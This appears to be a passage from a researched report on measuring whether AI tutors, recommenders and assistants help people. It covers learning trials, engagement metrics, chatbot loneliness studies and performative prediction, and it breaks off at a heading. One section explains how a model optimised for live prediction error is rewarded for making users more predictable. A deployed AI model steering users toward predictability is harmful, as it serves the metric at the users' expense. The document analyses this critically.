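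GPT Base's wrong answers don't seem to explain the loss. Its reasoning errors lowered students' marks on the affected practice problems but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", while students with GPT Tutor increasingly offered their own attempts as the sessions went on. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such trials randomly assign the software, not how students use it, so the copying explanation is plausible but not established.

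Current models are much better at school mathematics than the GPT-4 of 2023, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice marks by about 36 percentage points on problems it never got wrong, compared with 14 overall. A more accurate model would therefore make practice marks look even better, while giving students less reason to think for themselves.

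The exam came straight after practice, and each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the trial gives little evidence of whether students would retain what they learned or could solve new kinds of problem. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also stressed that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

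### Trials that found gains

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week study of 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in a class where students worked through problems with experienced instructors. The tutor followed the same teaching principles as the class. Students learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The comparison is demanding because such classes usually work well. But the gains were immediate and on material new to the students, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered or how well an AI tutor helps with later, harder work.

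In Google's trial with Eedi, the size of the gain depended on how it was measured. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, they received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a person. The table gives the share who then succeeded.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Guessing |
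|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any further question on the topic, including the retry | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

Human tutors beat written hints by 26 percentage points on the retry, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit, where students had to apply what they had learned to a new topic. Much of the improvement on the retry must therefore have come from help with that particular question. LearnLM and the human tutors were almost tied on the first two measures. LearnLM led by 5.5 points on the new topic, but this may be chance, since the plausible range ran from a deficit of 1.4 points to a lead of 12.4. The result also reflects the work of LearnLM's human supervisors, who approved every message before students saw it.

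The newest studies cover longer courses or test students later. The trial by Li and colleagues at 19 universities found higher scores on AI-free examinations at the end of a term. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or other AI tools, with no special tutoring instructions. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference was just short of conventional statistical significance.

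Another advantage of the later test, given a week after the first, is that nobody broke the rules. Students with AI were more likely to break them during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

They also read the chat logs and grouped the AI users by whether the AI explained things, wrote the essay, or did both. The table shows the difference between each group and the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

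| What the AI did | Share of AI users | First essay, AI allowed | Second essay, a week later without AI | Test, a week later without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Wrote | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who had the AI write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This is weak evidence that delegating caused the poor results, because these students chose how to use the AI and the bottom row probably describes fewer than ten people. It does show that the quality of assisted work can be a poor predictor of how well students do alone.

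To see how typical their result was, Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomized trials that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. In one of the largest trials, the LearnLM team assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either to ordinary lessons or to use Google's Gemini as a guide in half their lessons. After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini were 0.26 standard deviations ahead. But in a trial at the Technical University of Munich, programming students who used either ChatGPT or a purpose-built tutor did better on an exercise yet learned no more than students without AI.

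Holding back answers doesn't always help. Of six trials that steered some students towards using the same AI tool for learning, four found that this raised test scores and two did not. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an economics exam from textbook extracts. Free use of an AI tutor raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations. When students had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The tutor drew its explanations from the reading, and the exam didn't repeat exercises whose answers students could have copied, which may be why free access did no harm.

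AI tutors can also do about as well as people. *StudentBench* tested students on full-length sections of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, before and after tutoring. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning that the gains differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. That margin is almost as large as the whole class-level gain in Li and colleagues' trial, so the two kinds of tutoring could still differ by enough to matter to students.

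### Feeling that you have learned

Students' own impressions would be easier to collect than test results, but they were inaccurate. After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did worse than students without AI but did not report having learned less or performed worse. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better, although they hadn't. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help, by about 2 minutes with GPT Base and 4 with GPT Tutor. This was more reasonable than it looks, because the AI would have raised their marks if they had been allowed to use it in the exam.

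Students can also fail to notice that they have learned more. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI access scored higher on a knowledge test than those without it but rated their own knowledge no higher. When asked a week later how much AI affected scores, students who had used no AI guessed that it added 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9. Those with access guessed 3.0. Using the tool seems to have made students' estimates of its effect more accurate, but their ratings of their own knowledge didn't reflect the extra learning.

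The best-known evidence on this question comes from human teaching. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty, Kestin and colleagues randomly assigned physics students at Harvard to a polished lecture or an active class, where they tried to solve problems themselves before the instructor explained them. Both groups used the same materials. Students in the active class scored higher on a test but felt that they had learned less. The researchers attribute this partly to the extra effort, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly. Effort may also explain why workers with a planning aid in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment rated their AI less helpful, although their work was better. A chatbot's fluent solution can make students feel that they understand the material, just as a smooth lecture does.

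Kestin and colleagues' students learned more from the AI tutor and were also more motivated, so feelings and results don't always conflict. But an operator who has only the ratings can't tell whether the two agree. In Li and colleagues' trial, 16 times as many students said the AI tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. However, only 41% of those invited answered, and the survey had no comparison group because it covered only classes that had the tools. Students showed no such enthusiasm in the ordinary course evaluations, which did have a comparison group.

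### Which measures count as evidence of learning

A test of learning has to be unaided, because otherwise it measures the student and the tutor together. *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), which compares two versions of a mathematics tutor, switched off hints, feedback and the bars showing students their estimated skills during the tests. The test should also come after a delay, since students forget. Contractor and Reyes's students kept only about half of their advantage after a week, although the estimates are too imprecise to give a reliable figure for the decline. Some of the problems should also be new, so that students can't succeed by remembering a worked solution. A test can meet one of these conditions and miss another. The Turkish exam was unaided but immediate and close to the practice material, while the next-unit question at Eedi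 involved a new topic but came soon after the help.

Before choosing a test, the operator of a tutor should decide whether students need to be able to work without AI, which depends on the students' considered interests. If students will always have AI, a test without it may measure the wrong thing for some skills. A manager who needs one chart a year may be better off letting AI draw it, and a course on working with AI should test students with the tools they will use. Bastani and colleagues argue that people need skills of their own to catch AI's errors. This argument weakens as models improve, but students also need earlier skills to learn later ones, and someone who can't follow the algebra will struggle to say what the AI should calculate.

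An operator can run a small version of such a test in a live product. Suppose a tutor gives 200 students at least a 95% chance of knowing a skill. A week later, it asks each of them one new question on that skill, with all help switched off. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, at least 86% should answer correctly. If only 60% do, the share who know the skill is

(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 57%

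The other students may have forgotten the skill or may never have had it. To tell these apart, the operator can test a random half of the students on the same day instead. If that half also scores around 60%, the tutor's estimates were too high from the start, probably because it was counting its own help as the students' knowledge.

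## Engagement and return visits in recommenders and assistants

The operator of an AI tutor can test students without the tutor's help. Video feeds and general assistants have no equivalent test, so their operators usually look at engagement, or how much people use the system.

| Measure | Usual way of counting it |
|---|---|
| Click rate | Clicks divided by items shown |
| Watch time | Minutes of video played per user per day |
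| Messages | Messages sent per user or per conversation |
| Session length | Time or items between a user's first action and a long gap, often 30 minutes |
| Return rate | Share of users who come back within a stated period, such as a week |

These figures depend on conventions, such as how many minutes of inactivity end a session. If an operator cuts that limit from 30 minutes to 10, a visit with a 15-minute break in the middle is counted as two shorter sessions instead of one.

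### The argument from revealed preference

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. Engagement provides some evidence of what users want, because a person who watches videos for 20 minutes has given up 20 minutes of something else, whereas people can state a preference in a survey without giving anything up. The full argument depends on four premises.

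1. Users are free to leave and have other things they could do.
2. They stay only if they would, on reflection, judge staying to be worth more than those other things.
3. Using the system more gives them more of what they value.
4. A rise in use during a short test would last.

If all four hold, a version that people use more is a version that serves them better.

People are mostly free to leave a phone app they open in the evening. Office workers whose employer provides a single assistant have less choice, and the number of messages they send each week may mainly reflect their workload. Autoplay also makes continued viewing a weaker sign of choice, because the next video starts unless the user stops it.

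### Choosing on impulse

People who are free to leave may still stay longer than they would like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to guests eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, even though some guests hoped it would go away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead and whose judgement counts as what the user really wants. It has four quantities:

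- v: the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W: the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the same time.
- q: the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p: the probability that an item tempts the impulsive side to continue.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user gains nothing more but keeps watching until an item fails to tempt. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Therefore

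items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and the user stays away if the net value would be negative. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
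| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform can lengthen sessions from five items to six by holding the user's interest, which makes a session more valuable to the user, or by adding temptation, which makes it less valuable. Session length alone doesn't show which happened. If the platform can change only temptation, sessions are longest, at 7.5 items, just before the user quits the platform, when they are worth nothing to the user.

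People often enjoy the things that tempt them, so more tempting items can also be more valuable. If v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 rise in p, net value climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.86, where sessions are longest, at almost 11 items. Session length is therefore a good guide to net value only up to p = 0.5.

In this model, return visits are better evidence than session length because the reflective side controls them. But they are an imprecise measure, since the user returns to a feed worth 0.2 per session as readily as to one worth 2.5. Real people also open apps out of habit, which would make return visits even weaker evidence.

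Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on advertising revenue. The model can't show how common the problem is. It also treats the user's reflective side as always right, but someone who half regrets an evening of silly videos may still have been right to watch them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can look for such a conflict by asking people about the items a ranking chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it. They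 also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets mixed in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
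| Tweet was partisan | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. But people only slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the newest-first feed. People deliberately choose which accounts to follow, and the ranking amplified anger beyond what those choices would have produced.

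Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted in the survey, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed based on stated wishes could therefore show people less of what their opponents think.

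That drawback may be avoidable, because when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show people more from their own side. They also chose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so few civil tweets from opponents may have been available. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study predates Twitter's renaming as X, so it isn't evidence about the feed X runs today.

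### When a shorter visit is better

Even users who never act on impulse may want to use a system less, because they want to finish many tasks quickly. Search engines used to treat a query as a failure if the user neither clicked on a result nor searched again. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that the results page may already have answered the question, for example with a weather report or an exchange rate. They called this good abandonment.

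Li and colleagues sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs in the United States, Japan and China in autumn 2008. Judging from the query alone, they estimated that an ideal results page could have answered 54.8% of the abandoned queries on American phones and 31.8% of those on American computers. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for computers in Japan. These are upper bounds on good abandonment, because Google's actual results didn't always contain the answer. When the researchers checked those results for the answerable queries, the page clearly or possibly gave the answer for 70% on phones and 56% on computers. Good abandonment is probably more common today, since search engines often write out an answer above the links.

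*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that when a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better next to bad results. Bing's executives were using its share of all searches and its revenue as long-term goals, so the bug looked like an improvement by those measures.

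Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

In an A/B test, the experimenters set the number of users in each group, so the change being tested can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied, because they bring more of their questions to Bing. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but they also fall if people give up, so the operator has to check that users completed their tasks.

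For example, someone who visits Bing 10 times a month and makes 2 queries per visit makes 20 queries a month. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22. If the person then loses patience and visits only 8 times, it falls to 17.6. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in another experiment, in which Bing deliberately worsened its results. Users first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

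The same split works for assistants:

messages per user = tasks per user × messages per task

Suppose weekly messages per user rise from 30 to 36. Users may be bringing 12 tasks instead of 10, at 3 messages each, which suggests that they find the assistant worth using for more things. Or they may still bring 10 tasks but send 3.6 messages for each. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to identify the individual tasks, since a single conversation can contain several. A rise in messages per task is still ambiguous, because one user may be working through a contract clause by clause while another is explaining for the third time which clause they meant. Reading a sample of the longer conversations would show which is more common.

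Return visits are ambiguous too. Someone who used to ask for a spreadsheet formula every morning may stop because they have learned to write formulas, because an agent now updates the whole spreadsheet at once, or because they have switched to a competitor. OpenAI's view that frequent return is a good sign suits small, recurring tasks but not a job search, where success gives the user a reason to stop. An operator should therefore decide for each kind of task, before seeing the results, whether a rise or a fall would count as an improvement.

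### Short tests and long-term use

Even when an operator knows whether a metric should rise or fall, a short test can lead to the wrong conclusion because users take time to change their habits. A two-week test of the Bing bug might have ended before any users stopped coming back.

Google studied this problem with ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) tested whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. They showed one group of users a changed set of ads, typically for about three months, and then treated that group and a comparison group identically. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned.

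To follow users' learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a group redrawn every day from people who normally saw the usual ads. On any given day, this daily group and the long-term group saw ads chosen in the same way, but only the long-term group was used to them. If the daily group clicked on 5.0% of the ads and the long-term group on 4.5%, the long exposure would have reduced people's willingness to click by a tenth. In the real experiments, willingness to click gradually settled at a new level that depended on the quality of the ads people had seen. Although a short test might have favoured more ads, Google then cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and they report that this was good for both users and the business.

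#### Predicting the long term from early measures

Three months is too long to wait for most product decisions. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. The operator of an assistant could apply their method as follows:

1. Use old logs to find a formula that predicts whether someone will still be a user after six months, based on their first week. It might include days of use, completed tasks and complaints.
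2. Run a one-week A/B test and apply the formula to every user in both groups.
3. Take the difference between the two groups' average predictions as the estimated long-term effect.

If each extra day of use in the first week is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of staying, and a new version adds half a day, the predicted gain is 2 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using only employment in the first six quarters, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when they used the full nine years of data.

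The key assumption is that the version affects the outcome only through the early measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states this formally: once you know someone's early measures and background, also knowing which version they had must not improve your prediction of the outcome. Suppose the extra half day came from a more confident tone, and some of the confident answers were wrong. Users might discover the errors in the third month and leave. The first week's data would not reflect this, so the formula would still predict a 2-point gain.

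The link between early and late behaviour must also be causal and hold for the new change. People with a lot of free time may use an assistant more in the first week and also stay longer, so estimates from old logs can overstate the benefit of an extra day of early use. The early measure can also stop predicting later behaviour once a team tries to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a team that finds that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60, then sends a notification every seven days.

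#### Current practice

Sigerson and colleagues report the views of specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met for a day to compare methods. The specialists generally preferred simple predictions to elaborate ones. Measuring the outcome itself over a short period is often hard to improve on, for instance using the effect on daily users in the first week to estimate the effect after six months. People who have to act on a complicated index may also stop trusting it if nobody can explain why it moved.

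Participants agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But participants named some exceptions, including changes to content quality.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off rules against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
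| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

Operators checking whether their system serves people better will often be testing changes of this kind, so it is only partly reassuring that reversals are generally rare. Netflix's comparison also couldn't have detected a reversal that took two years to appear. Platforms usually end clearly harmful experiments early, so there is little long-term evidence about bad changes.

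Even when a short test shows the right direction of an effect, its estimate of the size can be far off. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady proportional rate, a one-week test captures only about 15% of it.

These methods predict how much people will use a product or how much money it will make, but not whether users will be better off.

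### Chatbot use and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured users' well-being directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

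People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a breakup, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

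Longer studies give some information about timing. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and that this use predicted later loneliness. The two may reinforce each other, but a change in someone's life could also have caused both.

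The strongest evidence of a causal effect comes from an experiment in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The request raised loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. An operator who tracked only use and ratings would have seen more use and pleasant conversations, but not these harms.

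The researchers assigned the conversations at random, so the request to have them must have caused the differences, apart from chance or uneven dropout. But people who choose to talk to an AI every day may fare better than the average French participant who was asked to. In the earlier study of emotional support, AI's advantage over human partners came mainly from people who had chosen it.

Other experiments found no harm, and some found short-term relief. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Talking to a supportive chatbot every day reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence in a journal, but texting a randomly chosen student did reduce it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, and on most days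 they were also less lonely than a control group.

These results are compatible with the French ones if conversations bring relief for an evening but, over a month, replace some time with friends. A survey at the end of each conversation would measure the relief, but an operator would have to ask users about their social lives some weeks later to measure the lost time with friends.

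## Predicting users better, or making them easier to predict

Operators of personalized systems track how well the system predicts each user's next action more often than they survey users weeks later to see how their lives have changed. Better predictions should help a system choose suitable videos or leave people alone when they are busy. But predictions also improve when users become easier to predict, and the system itself may have caused that.

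### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a video app forecasts, before it shows each of 100 videos, how likely a user is to finish it. The user finishes 70. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Forecasts are calibrated if the videos given a 70% chance get finished about 70% of the time. Log loss scores the probabilities themselves. It averages, over all forecasts,

−ln(probability given to what actually happened)

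so lower is better. A forecast of 95% costs 0.05 if the user finishes the video and 3.00 if not.

| Version | Forecasts | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for every video | 70% | 0.93 |
| B | 70% for every video | 70% | 0.61 |
| C | 80% for 50 videos (40 finished), 60% for the other 50 (30 finished) | 70% | 0.59 |

Accuracy is the same for all three versions because each one predicts that the user will finish every video. Unlike A, version B is calibrated, which matters if the app acts on the probability, for example by playing a video automatically above 90%. But B uses no information about the videos and only repeats the user's past average, which can be computed without a model. An operator should therefore compare forecasts with that average, and here only C beats it, by a small margin. Without the comparison, 95% accuracy would look impressive even for a user who finishes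 95% of all videos.

The system also has to record each forecast before the user acts. If it can revise the forecast ten seconds into the video, it will score well just by detecting that the user hasn't swiped away.

### Forecasts by personalized assistants

Recent tests of personalized assistants measure how well they predict what users want, but often without a user to confirm the answer. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether language models can fill in details that people leave out of a request. For example, if someone who has booked a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact car asks for a flight, the model should choose economy class. The table gives GPT-5's scores on requests with no other clues.

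| How often the missing detail appears in the user's history | Given the whole history | With a preference memory |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Once | 48.1 | 76.2 |
| Never | 21.2 | 39.9 |

The preference memory is a written guess about what the user likes. After each session, a model revises the guess and keeps the new version only if it fits the record so far. The memory helped most when the model could reuse an earlier choice. Even with the memory, scores were low when the model had to apply a preference to something new.

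The correct answers are labels that Yoon and colleagues constructed. They assembled many of the histories from separate dialogues and made sure one preference dominated each. A high score therefore shows that a model can find a consistent pattern. A real person might eat cheaply to afford business class, but the test would count business class as a wrong answer.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant to decide when to speak up unasked. They compared its decisions with whether a user, played by a language model, would accept an interruption at that moment. They matched 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user, 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 had also helped generate the training data, so the assistant may mostly have learned to predict GPT-4.1.

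A simple baseline might have done almost as well. Before training, the assistant's decisions matched GPT-4.1's 14% of the time. Since each decision was to speak or stay silent, reversing every decision would have raised the match rate to 86%, unless some mismatches were unusable answers.

Xuan and colleagues also asked 34 real people to choose between personalized and ordinary replies, and the participants preferred the personalized one in 62% of comparisons. But the assistant had tailored those replies to invented characters the participants knew nothing about. The result suggests the replies were better in general, but can't show that the assistant predicted what these participants wanted.

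### What the log leaves out

Even a log of real users makes a system's predictions look better than they are, because it contains reactions only to what the system chose to show. If a recommender never offers someone documentaries, the log can't show that its predictions about documentaries are wrong. A log can miss a lot in this way. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing on Netflix came from recommendations.

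The same gap distorts comparisons between systems. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that testing a new recommender on an old one's log favours recommenders that resemble the old one. A new system gets no credit for finding better items, because users never saw them.

Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this. It uses the log of one system to estimate how another would have done, by giving more weight to the items that the new system would show more often. Each reaction gets the weight

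probability that the new system shows the item / probability that the old system showed it

Suppose the old system showed comedies 90% of the time and documentaries 10%. In 1,000 showings, the user finished 450 of 900 comedies and 80 of 100 documentaries, or 53% overall. A new system would show each kind half the time. Each finished documentary therefore counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times and each finished comedy 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times, so the new system's estimated completion rate is (80 × 5 + 450 × 0.56) / 1,000, or about 65%. This is inverse propensity weighting again, applied to what the system showed instead of to who left a rating.

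The method needs a log of how likely each item was to appear, and it is unreliable for kinds of items the old system rarely showed. If documentaries had made up 1% of showings, ten reactions would each count 50 times, and the estimate would depend mostly on chance. If the old system had shown no documentaries, there would be no reactions to weight.

The remedy is to choose a small share of items at random. In a feed of 400 videos a day, a 2% share means eight random videos per user, and a million users would produce eight million reactions a day to videos selected without the system's predictions. But people see worse videos as a result. If users finish 30% of the videos the system picks and 10% of the random ones, the overall completion rate falls from 30% to 29.6%. Some items are unsuitable for random display, so operators have to draw from a vetted pool, and the results then apply only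 to that pool. An assistant can't give random medical advice, but it could choose at random between two acceptable answers.

In an experiment described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, it replaced some of each group's recommendations with titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. These changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so the harm to users was probably modest.

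A system that retrains on its own log can also change how people behave without changing what they like. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike for a while, then returned to the level that perfect recommendations would have produced. When the recommenders retrained after every round, choices kept growing more alike, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they chose. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. These users would be easier to predict from what similar people do.

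In an early trial, weighting the data made choices less alike and more valuable to users. But weighting addresses biased logs, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats changes in taste as a separate problem, because logs can be biased even when tastes don't change.

### Two worlds with the same log

A hypothetical recommender shows a user 100 crime series and predicts that the user will finish each one. It is right 60 times. A year later it makes the same prediction for 100 other crime series and is right 90 times. Its accuracy could have risen because it got better at predicting the user, because it made the user easier to predict, or for some other reason.

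In the learning world, the user has always liked 60% of crime series, and the recommender has learned which ones to pick. In the shifting world, the recommender still picks crime series indiscriminately, but a year of watching them has made the user fonder of the genre and willing to finish 90% of them.

| | Learning world | Shifting world |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, first 100 shown | 60 | 60 |
| Finished, last 100 shown | 90 | 90 |
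| Would have finished, last 100 if shown at the start | 90 | 60 |
| Would finish, 100 random crime series at the end | 60 | 90 |

The log contains only the first two rows, so it could hold exactly the same titles, dates and reactions in both worlds. Any calculation on it would then give the same result in both, including log loss, calibration and the user's past average, which rises to 90% either way.

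The random series in the last row would distinguish the two cases. If the user finishes random crime series no more often than before, the recommender has become better at choosing, but if the user now finishes 90% of them, the user's taste has changed. A survey at the start would provide similar evidence if it asked about a random sample of series, including some the recommender would show only later.

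Random items can't show why a user's taste changed. The user may have acquired the new taste from a friend or a hit series. To attribute the change to the recommender, the operator also needs comparable users who were randomly assigned to see fewer crime series.

### Predictions that influence the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a prediction can also make itself wrong. A forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to take another road.

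Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people live with that model. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θₛ)

The model is the best predictor of the world its own use has created, so retraining it on new data does not change it.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, which can also represent a user's taste. Suppose that, without any influence, a user would finish 60% of crime series, and that each point the forecast is above 50% adds 0.3 points to the actual rate. A forecast of 60% raises the rate to 63%. The operator retrains the model to forecast 63%, and the rate rises to 63.9%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at about 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the error measure is well behaved and people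 don't react too strongly to the forecasts.

The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't have the lowest error. In this example, that would be a forecast of 75%:

| Forecast | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.0% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% (lowest error) | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The 75% forecast is too high, but it scores best because it makes the user more likely to finish, and people who nearly always do the same thing are easier to predict. An operator that optimized for the lowest error in live use would therefore reward the model for making its user more predictable.

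A stable model can also be much worse than the alternatives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point arrive at the model with the highest error. The operator might not notice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal from the data that results from using it. The theory also defines a good model only by its prediction error, so the bank's forecasts could be stable and accurate even if some of the borrowers who default would have repaid at a lower rate.

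### Simulated users whose tastes shift

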